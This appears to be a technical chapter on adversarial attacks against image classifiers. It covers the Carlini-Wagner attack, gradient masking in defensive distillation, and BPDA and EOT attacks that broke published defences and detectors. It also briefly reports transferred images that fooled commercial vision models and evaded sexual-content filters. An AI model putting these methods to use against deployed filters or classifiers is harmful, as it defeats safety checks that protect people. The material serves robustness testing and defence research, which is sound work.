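*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) states all of these settings: 20 steps of $\epsilon/4$ and three restarts, with the worst result counting for each image. The test used one small network design and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. With ordinary training, the network classified 91.6% of clean images correctly, but none of the 10,000 attacked ones at a budget of 0.1. After adversarial training at that budget, its robust accuracy was 73.0% at 0.1 but only 8.4% at 0.2.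 A PGD result at one budget is therefore sometimes a poor guide to robustness at larger budgets, even when the attack is run properly.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the minimum-norm problem and tested alternatives for each part of the penalty method. They first looked for a function $f$ that is zero or less exactly when the network gives the label $t$. The $L_2$ version of the attack then solves

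$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The constant $c$ now multiplies the network's term instead of the distance, so a larger $c$ puts more pressure on the label.

For $f$ they chose a logit margin:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The difference inside the outer brackets is how far the target's logit is below the highest of the others. With $\kappa = 0$, the setting they normally used, $f$ is zero whenever the target's logit is at least as high as every other logit. The search can then lower the total only by reducing the distance.

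To keep every value valid, they replaced the image by a new list of numbers $w$:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The function tanh turns any number into one between $-1$ and 1, so $x'_i$ lies between 0 and 1 whatever $w_i$ is. The attacker can then search over $w$ without limits, using an ordinary optimiser. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of earlier gradients. Plain gradient descent gave solutions of the same quality but took longer.

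The two-input example shows what $c$ does. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max(2a - b,\, 0).$$

As long as the margin is positive, setting the gradient to zero gives $\delta = (-c,\, c/2)$, which leaves a margin of $0.5 - 2.5c$. With $c = 0.1$, the best change is $(-0.1, 0.05)$ and the margin is still 0.25, so the attack fails even though the optimiser has found the exact minimum. At $c = 0.2$ the solution reaches the boundary at $(-0.2, 0.1)$. It stays there for any larger $c$, because going further adds distance and $f$ can't fall below zero.

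The attacker doesn't know in advance that the threshold for $c$ is 0.2, so they find it by binary search. The search starts with the range 0 to 1 and tries 0.5 and 0.25, which succeed, then 0.125 and 0.1875, which fail, then about 0.219, which succeeds. Each trial halves the remaining range. A single trial at $c = 0.1$ would have suggested that no adversarial example exists.

In this example a very large $c$ would also work, provided the optimiser found the exact minimum. On a real network, it can lead the optimiser to an adversarial example much further away than the nearest one. The distance term has no slope at the original image, so the optimiser starts in whatever direction lowers $f$ fastest, and if $c$ is large, the distance term has little effect on the steps that follow. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that above 1 it always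 succeeded but made larger changes. In 70% of cases, the smallest $c$ that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best they found for any $c$, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

The attack can start from several random points near the image, for the same reason as PGD. It also has to round its solution, because image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding can undo a very small change, in which case the attack repairs the result by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

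The parameter $\kappa$ controls how confident the network must be in the target class. With $\kappa = 20$, $f$ keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 20, so the search continues well past the decision boundary. The resulting change is larger than needed to fool this network, but the extra margin helps the attacker fool a different one.

### Counting pixels, and limiting the largest change

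Gradient descent doesn't work directly on $L_0$, since the number of altered pixels jumps from one whole number to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead run the $L_2$ attack repeatedly. At first it may change every pixel. After each success, they estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering $f$ by multiplying the change by the gradient at that pixel. They restore the original value of the pixel that contributed least, bar the attack from changing it again and rerun the attack from the previous solution. When the $L_2$ attack fails, they use the last successful set of altered pixels, which is small but not necessarily the smallest possible. Restoring the pixel with the smallest change instead is simpler, but it left about 1.5 times as many pixels altered.

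$L_\infty$ causes a different problem, because it depends only on the largest change. If one value has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty applies to the first alone. The optimiser lowers that one, lets the other grow, and then swaps back. Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0)$$

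The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Each time the attack succeeds with all changes below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and runs again, until it fails. Both versions start with a very small $c$ and double it until the attack works.

### Seven losses compared

The logit margin was one of seven candidates for $f$. Carlini and Wagner tested each candidate with three ways of keeping pixel values valid: the tanh change of variables; projected descent, which clips the image after every step; and clipped descent, which leaves the search variable free but clips it inside $f$. They attacked 1,000 instances with each combination, using 20 rounds of binary search over $c$ and 10,000 Adam steps per round.

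The table gives the MNIST results with the change of variables. In the average case the target is a random wrong label, and in the worst case it is the wrong label hardest to reach. The mean distances include only successful attacks.

| What $f$ measures | Mean $L_2$ distance, average case | Success, average case | Success, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
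| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| Another logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Gap between logits | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| Smoothed gap between logits | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

Cross-entropy found an adversarial example every time, but the changes were on average 25% larger than with the logit margin. The probability gap has the lowest mean change in the table only because it failed on more than half of the attempts, presumably the harder ones. Those failures would mislead a tester more than the larger changes would, because someone who had picked the probability gap, with the same network and optimiser, would have concluded that most of these attacks were impossible.

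The method for keeping pixel values valid mattered less. For the logit margin, the average distance was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with projected descent and 4.11 with clipped descent. Clipped descent can get stuck because once a variable passes the limit, small changes to it don't affect the image, so its gradient is zero. Projected descent did slightly better here than the change of variables, but it can work badly with optimisers that use momentum from earlier steps, because each clipping changes the input in a way the momentum doesn't account for.

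### Why the loss mattered

A single $c$ has to balance distance against $f$ throughout the search, which works only if the slope of $f$ stays roughly constant. The slope of a probability varies too much for this. With two classes, the slope of the target's probability $F_t$ with respect to its own logit is $F_t(1 - F_t)$. When the target trails by 14 logits, $F_t$ and the slope are both a little under one in a million. At the boundary, $F_t$ is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, about 300,000 times larger.

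$c$ must therefore be very large to move the search away from the original image. But near the boundary, where the slope is much steeper, the same $c$ makes the distance term negligible. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient rose from about one millionth near the original image to one half at the closest adversarial example, and that the "shortfall from 0.5" loss needed an average $c$ of about a million. The logit margin avoids this problem because the logits change almost linearly between the two images.

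They say that the same argument explains the poor result for cross-entropy, but this is less convincing. The argument does apply to the loss for the correct class, $-\log F_y$, whose slope is close to zero when the network is confident. But the loss for the target, $-\log F_t$, has a slope close to 1 when the target is improbable, so a search that lowers it doesn't start with a near-zero slope. The paper's formula for this candidate seems to have a misprinted sign, and doesn't settle whether the argument applies. Either way, cross-entropy did worse in the measurements, and the correct-class loss does have this weakness in practice. Defensive distillation, a defence that this attack later broke, made such gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

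### How the attacks compare on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner then compared their attacks with earlier ones on ordinary networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The table shows the $L_\infty$ attacks with a random target. Each cell gives the mean size of the successful changes, with the success rate in brackets. For FGSM and its many-step version, the researchers searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked on each image.

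| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Many small gradient-sign steps | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

Most of the improvement comes from taking more than one step. The many-step attack does almost as well as Carlini-Wagner on the two smaller datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it found slightly smaller changes when the attacker could pick the easiest target (0.0078 against 0.0092). The choice of method matters less for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where all three methods succeeded every time with a mean change of 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255. FGSM can therefore show that an undefended ImageNet network makes mistakes, but it is almost useless for testing whether an attacker can choose the mistake.

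The gains were larger under the other distances. DeepFool, an earlier $L_2$ attack, repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-10 it needed a mean distance of 0.85, against 0.17 for the Carlini-Wagner attack with the easiest target. Under $L_0$, the Carlini-Wagner attack could make the ImageNet network output a randomly chosen label by changing an average of 410 of about 89,000 pixels. The previous $L_0$ attack, JSMA, examined pixels in pairs and couldn't run on images that large.

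The mean $L_2$ distance for a random target on MNIST is 1.76 in this comparison but 3.47 in the comparison of losses, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It is therefore safer to compare distances within each experiment than between them.

An attack's strength depends partly on its implementation. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that versions of the same attack could give significantly different results. They found five programming errors in the code of some attacks. Many implementations also return the last image the search produced instead of the best one it found. To compare attacks fairly, Cinà and colleagues limit how many times each may run the network forwards or backwards, then measure how close it comes to the best result any attack achieved on each image. The smallest change that would fool the network is unknown, so even that best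 result may overestimate it.

A tester can use the same idea by running several attacks and keeping the worst outcome for each image, as AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, does. Targeted attacks can help even when any wrong label counts as a success. *Adversarial Frontiers* explains that the target then only guides the search, and the tester can keep any wrong label the search finds.

### Attacks without gradients

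All the methods so far need the network's weights. A black-box attacker has to get the same information in other ways.

Score-based attacks use the probabilities or logits that a system returns. The simplest kind estimates the gradient by raising and lowering each input value slightly. In the two-input example, raising $a$ from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a margin of 0.52, and lowering it to 0.49 gives 0.48. The difference of 0.04 over a distance of 0.02 is a slope of 2, which is the weight on $a$. The attacker can then follow the estimated gradient as PGD follows the real one. This method takes two queries per value, so an image with 3,072 values needs 6,144 queries for one gradient, and a 20-step attack would need over 120,000. Practical versions use fewer queries by changing many values at once in random directions, but their estimates are noisier.

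Decision-based attacks need only the final label. They start from an input that the network already gets wrong and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Suppose the attacker in the two-input example starts from (0, 1), where the margin is $-1$. Repeatedly halving the line between that point and the original input at (0.5, 0.5) locates the boundary near (0.33, 0.67), at a distance of 0.236 from the original. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then tries small sideways moves, keeps those that allow a closer approach, and works towards the optimum at (0.3, 0.6). This is slow because each query returns only a label.

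Transfer attacks use adversarial examples made on a substitute network and may need no queries to the target. Their success depends heavily on the substitute, as Mądry and colleagues found with their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. The table shows its accuracy on adversarial examples made on different networks, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

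| Network the attacker used | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy, also with adversarial training | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| The same design with ordinary training | 85.6% | 86.0% |

A 20-step white-box attack reduced the target's accuracy to 45.8%, but a developer who tested only with examples from the ordinarily trained network would have thought the target almost immune. Adversarial examples may therefore transfer poorly only because the tester chose a poor substitute network.

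Raising $\kappa$ makes transfer more likely. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and made adversarial examples on one to use against the other. The success rate rose steadily as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, reaching nearly 100% at 20. An example that only just crosses one network's boundary may fall short of another's, so minimum-norm examples are weak tests of transfer. Carlini and Wagner recommend using high-confidence examples as a separate check on any defence, because an attacker can easily get around a defence that doesn't stop transfer by attacking an undefended network and reusing the examples.

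From the number of queries a score-based or decision-based attack uses, an evaluator can estimate how much effort the attack would take an outsider and judge whether a limit on queries would help. A white-box test can't provide that estimate. Decision-based attacks can also show whether hiding the probabilities has made the network safer or only made the attacker's search longer.

Black-box attacks are also a check on the white-box test, since the strongest white-box attack must succeed at least as often as any black-box attack with the same budget. If a black-box attack finds adversarial examples for images where PGD found none, the robust accuracy measured with PGD is too high.

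## Why can a network look robust when it is not?

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or because the search missed one, and the measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Gradient masking is a common cause of failed searches. It occurs when a defence makes the network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

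The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which uses the nearest-neighbour classifier as an example. This classifier gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. Its answer stays constant over a region and then jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier often still fool it.

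### Defensive distillation

The first famous case of gradient masking was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used a version of softmax with an extra constant $T$, the temperature:

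$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature pulls the probabilities together. Logits of 5 and 1 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 at $T = 1$, but 0.51 and 0.49 at $T = 100$. The training then has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, on the ordinary labels.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
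3. Train a second network of the same design, again at the high temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature of the second network back to 1 and use it to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that large gradients make a network easy to attack, because a small change to the input then changes the output a lot. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l \frac{\partial Z_l}{\partial x_j}\right),$$

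so for fixed logits, a higher temperature means smaller gradients. They expected the weights to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, though they said the point needed more formal analysis.

The experiments seemed to support them. They used JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, to try to make the network assign each of 100 images to each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values. At a temperature of 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients also shrank, with an average size below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

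### Why the attacks failed

Training changes the logits, although the argument about gradients assumes they are fixed. In step 3, the loss depends only on the logits after division by $T$, so the network learns logits about $T$ times larger to get the same probabilities. Carlini and Wagner checked this by summing the absolute values of the logits for each image. The average sum was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100. Step 4 then removes the division but leaves the logits large.

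Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct class a logit of 5 and the wrong class a logit of 1. The wrong class has a probability of about 0.018, and the gradient is large enough to follow. After distillation, the logits are 500 and 100, and the wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-400}$, or $10^{-174}$. The usual 32-bit format cannot hold a positive number smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The correct class then gets a probability of exactly 1, the loss and its gradient are both zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in.

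The decision boundary hasn't moved, however, because it lies where the two logits are equal, and they stay equal when both are 100 times larger. In the earlier two-input example, the margin $2a - b$ becomes $200a - 100b$, but the nearest boundary point to (0.5, 0.5) is still (0.3, 0.6). A real distilled network has new weights, so its boundary won't be in exactly the same place, but nothing in the training procedure pushes it further from the images.

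Papernot and colleagues had set their software to 32-bit precision, so the tiny gradients that looked like evidence for the defence were probably stopping the attack from working.

Rounding explains why L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA in the original tests failed. Another version of JSMA uses the logits directly, so its gradients don't vanish, but it failed too. Carlini and Wagner blame the way it weighs every logit equally. It may leave a pixel unchanged, even though changing it would help the target class, because the change would also help a class with no chance of being predicted. They say that larger logits make this worse, but multiplying every logit by the same number wouldn't change which pixels the attack prefers, so this can't be the full explanation. FGSM also kept failing after the attacker divided the logits by $T$ to restore the gradient, and Carlini and Wagner say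 they can't explain why.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

Carlini and Wagner's first successful attack on defensive distillation, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), was a slightly modified JSMA. They divided the logits by the temperature $T$ before the softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST, the modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time against a network distilled at a temperature of 100, changing an average of 36 pixels. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels, so the distilled network was, if anything, easier to attack.

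They then used their general attack, whose logit-margin loss avoids the softmax. It succeeded on every image under all three distance measures. The table shows the mean size of the change needed to make the network assign a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
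| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances rose by about 80%. Even so, an $L_\infty$ change of 0.023 is only about 6 brightness levels out of 255, far less than the claimed protection.

They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But with the stronger $L_2$ attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature ($-0.05$), so raising the temperature had not made the network harder to fool.

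### Two tests for a new defence

Based on this case, Carlini and Wagner recommended attacking the defended network directly with a powerful attack. They also recommended the transfer check described earlier, which uses high-confidence examples from an undefended network.

The transfer test is useful because it does not use the defended network's gradients, so masking them can't interfere with it. Against distillation, transfer reached 100% only when the confidence parameter $\kappa$ was 40, twice the value needed between two ordinary networks, so a tester should keep raising $\kappa$ before concluding that transfer fails. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports a similar result with FGSM, a cruder attack. FGSM failed when applied directly to networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, but succeeded against all three when the attacker computed the change on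 a substitute network trained to imitate the target's outputs.

Carlini and Wagner also advise anyone whose defence stops an attack to find out why the attack failed. In this case the reason was superficial, and a small modification removed it.

Masking makes the attacker do more work, but the extra work can be small. Commercial AI models hide their gradients completely, because outsiders can't see the weights. Yet in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on public image models and used the resulting images to fool commercial models that answer questions about pictures. Their success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models, in tests of misidentifying people and evading filters for sexual content.

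### Three ways to obfuscate a gradient

Other defences turned out to have the same flaw as defensive distillation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can mask gradients, and a remedy for each. They call this kind of masking "obfuscated gradients" to distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training.

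Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step that the attacker can't differentiate. For example, a defence may clean up an image $x$ with a function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$. If $g$ rounds values, as JPEG compression does, a tiny change to $x$ usually leaves $g(x)$ the same, so the gradient is zero.

The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence when computing the output but replaces $g$ with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If $g$ changes the image only slightly, the attacker can simply pretend that it does nothing:

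$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Suppose we defend the two-input classifier by rounding each input to the nearest 0.1. At (0.5, 0.5) the true gradient is zero, so PGD never moves. With BPDA, the gradient of the margin is $(2, -1)$, so the attack lowers $a$ and raises $b$. After eight steps of 0.02 it reaches (0.34, 0.66), which rounds to (0.3, 0.7). The margin is now $-0.1$ and the classifier is wrong. The attack changed each input by 0.16, but without the defence it would have needed just over 1/6, so the rounding stopped PGD without providing any protection.

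The attacker has to keep the real $g$ in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and didn't work at all against another, presumably because it was then searching for errors in a different network.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, for example by resizing each image at random before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over the random transformations $t$:

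$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

If the true slope for an input value is 1 and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3, a single draw has the wrong sign 37% of the time. An average of 10 draws has the wrong sign about 15% of the time, and an average of 100 almost never does.

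Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a long loop before classifying. The gradient through a loop is a product with one factor per step. Over 100 steps, a gradient that halves at each step shrinks by a factor of about $10^{30}$, and one that doubles grows by the same factor.

The remedy is reparameterisation. Suppose the loop $g$ moves any input to the nearest "natural-looking" image. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ that produces only images that the loop leaves alone, and searches over its input $z$:

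$$x = h(z), \quad g(h(z)) = h(z), \quad \text{so} \quad f(g(x)) = f(h(z))$$

The loop has dropped out of the last expression, so the attacker no longer has to differentiate through it.

### Seven of nine defences at one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat model stated in each paper, though Athalye and colleagues round this to "seven of nine" in their conclusion.

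The table compares each defence's accuracy under the attacks in its own paper with its accuracy under the new attacks. The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | What it does | Original claim | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each input value into a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
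| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Flags images with unusual neighbours inside the network | An attack designed to evade it never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | Tested only with a one-step attack | 0% |
| Randomisation | Resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |
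| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one that a generator can make | Over 95% for the strongest version | 55% |

Most of the successful attacks used BPDA or EOT. The paper that introduced the randomisation defence had dismissed an attack on many more random patterns as computationally impossible, but EOT needs only a sample of them. A network with a random defence might also be wrong once and right the next time, so Athalye and colleagues repeated each test and counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong 10 times out of 10. Accuracy was still 0% for randomisation and below 10% for stochastic activation pruning.

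LID's creators proposed it only as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues didn't need its gradients to evade it. They ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the original classifier. LID classified 97% of these as harmless, almost the same as the 98% for unaltered images.

The attacks only partly broke Defense-GAN, which searches for the generator's closest match to each input. Reparameterisation found adversarial examples among the generator's own images every time, and the average change was less than 1.5 times the size needed to fool an undefended network. These examples would fool the defence if its search always found the closest match. The actual search is imperfect and replaced them with slightly different images, so the attack failed. BPDA then reduced accuracy to 55%. The study can't show whether this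 remaining accuracy comes from real robustness or from the imperfect search.

Some of the defences had been reported to work better when combined with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was reported to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The new attack cut this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined network had been trained against a weak attack and failed against a stronger one. Adding thermometer encoding made the network *less* robust, although the original evaluation had shown a large improvement.

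The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and a variant had about 15% at half that budget. The variant's developers had tested it with a strong attack from the start, so they had claimed only 16%.

### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each is a result that shouldn't occur if the attack is searching properly.

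- *A black-box attack beats the white-box attack.* The best white-box attack can't be worse than a black-box one, so the gradients are probably misleading it.
- *One step beats many steps.* An attack with many small steps can correct its direction along the way, so it should find at least as many errors as one large step. If it finds fewer, it has probably got stuck near the start, at a point that the large step jumps over.
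- *An unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success.* With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with anything. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same plain grey, for which a classifier has only one answer. If there are ten equally common classes, its accuracy can't be above 10%. Any attack that leaves much more than that has missed errors that certainly exist.
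- *Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.* Random changes are such a weak attack that trying 100,000 of them shouldn't succeed where following the gradient fails.
- *A larger budget doesn't give more success.* Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so success should rise with the budget.

The second sign applies only to attacks on the network itself, not to the earlier experiment with printed photographs, where the one-step attack worked best for a different reason.

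For three of the seven defences, at least one result in the original evaluation that seemed to show robustness was also a sign that the test was flawed. The paper on thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. The attack designed to evade LID never succeeded, even though it had no distance limit. An attack on Defense-GAN, also with no limit, succeeded at most 30% of the time.

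Signs of gradient masking still appear in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tested classifiers that read marks on ballot papers. Even with a budget of 255/255, which allows any image, one many-step attack left a network with 16% accuracy. On another network, the one-step attack reduced accuracy to 0% at that budget, but the many-step attacks did not. The researchers concluded that gradients were masked when the attacks used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and then worked to improve the attack.

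That is the right response, because a warning sign shows that the test is unreliable but not how robust the network is. The adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding showed a clear warning sign and still kept 30% of its accuracy under the better attack.

### When the signs are absent

Athalye and colleagues caution that their list may not cover every case of masked gradients. Most of the signs compare one attack with another, so they can miss masking when both attacks are weak. Suppose a network's true worst-case accuracy is 10%. A white-box attack, partly hampered by masked gradients, lowers accuracy to 50%, and a weak black-box attack lowers it to 60%. The white-box attack is the stronger of the two, as expected, and its success rate may rise smoothly to 100% as the budget grows. None of the signs appears, even though the reported robustness is 40 points too high.

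Researchers still sometimes treat the absence of signs of gradient masking as proof that there is none. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. SPSA did worse than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the others don't mask their gradients. But SPSA used only 16 or 32 random samples for each estimate, and an attack this noisy could easily do worse than PGD even if PGD was working badly. SPSA's better result on the remaining type of model was more informative, because it did reveal masking.

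A failed transfer attack is weak evidence for a similar reason. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues against masking partly because white-box attacks had an effect and transfer attacks had almost none. But transfer can also fail because the substitute is too different from the target, as happened with the adversarially trained network in the previous section. *Fluently Lying* acknowledges that it left out black-box attacks that query the detector.

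A tester cannot rule out gradient masking just because a network has no rounding step, random step or long loop. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less confident in the correct class, can mask gradients even when all three are absent. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable networks. In both cases the masking came from training, so inspecting the network's design would not have revealed it.

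A network can also look robust because the attack is faulty. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) separates failures caused by the network's gradients from failures in the attack's code, and proposes automatic checks for both. One check catches the coding fault mentioned earlier, in which an attack returns its last image even if it has already found a better one.

Bugs can also make a defence look worse than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a recent defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe masking, and that new attacks cut its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. An earlier version of the report had to be corrected because of a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, which checking the size of every change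 would have caught.

A more careful approach is to plan the test on the assumption that the gradients may be masked. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) acknowledges that one layer of its proposed network obfuscates gradients. Its tests therefore take gradients from smooth substitutes, add a strong attack that uses no gradients, and report the lowest accuracy that any attack produces. That accuracy is still only an upper bound on the network's robustness, but it doesn't depend on one kind of gradient being useful.

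*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure that handles gradient masking across fixed models, random models, models that combine text with images, and AI agents. Even a tester who has ruled out masking may have run an attack that optimizes the wrong objective, despite having good gradients.

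## Why do defences fail even when their authors test them carefully?

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Full access to a network doesn't make an attack adaptive. For example, if a developer adds a filter that rejects suspicious images, ordinary PGD on the classifier behind it uses the classifier's weights but ignores the filter, so it hardly tests the defence. Most people who propose defences now know this and try adaptive attacks on their own work. Other researchers have still broken many of these defences, usually with methods the developers could have used themselves.

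### Ten detectors

By 2017, several groups had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors against three kinds of attacker. One doesn't know there is a detector, one knows everything about it, and one knows how it works but has to train a substitute.

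Some detectors did badly even against attackers who didn't know about them. One, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best of the trained versions caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

To evade a detector on purpose, the attacker has to put it into the loss. Carlini and Wagner did this by treating the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes, and let $Z_D(x)$ be a detector score that is positive when the detector would reject the image. The combined classifier, $G$, keeps the original $N$ logits as they are and gives the extra class the logit

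$$G_{\text{adv}}(x) = \big(1 + Z_D(x)\big) \times \max_{1 \le k \le N} Z_F(x)_k .$$

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of $1.5 \times 8 = 12$, so $G$ outputs the extra class. If the score is $-0.25$, the extra class has a logit of $0.75 \times 8 = 6$, so $G$ outputs the classifier's original answer. Any image that $G$ assigns to the attacker's target class therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector, so the attacker can run the usual attack on $G$. Multiplying by the highest logit keeps the extra class on the same scale as the others, so a single value of the attack's constant $c$ can work.

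Against a detector that was a second network, this attack succeeded every time on MNIST, with a mean $L_2$ distance of 2.31 compared with 2.05 without a detector. Against the detector that reads inner layers, the mean distance on CIFAR-10 rose by a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes were still invisible.

The detectors had partly learned a peculiarity of MNIST. One of them used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a combination of patterns, ordered from most to least variation in the training data. The last patterns contributed far more to adversarial digits than to real ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the picture, where real digits almost always have pixels of exactly zero and ordinary attacks leave slightly positive ones. They could evade the detector by leaving the last patterns unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, real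 and adversarial images did not differ in this way.

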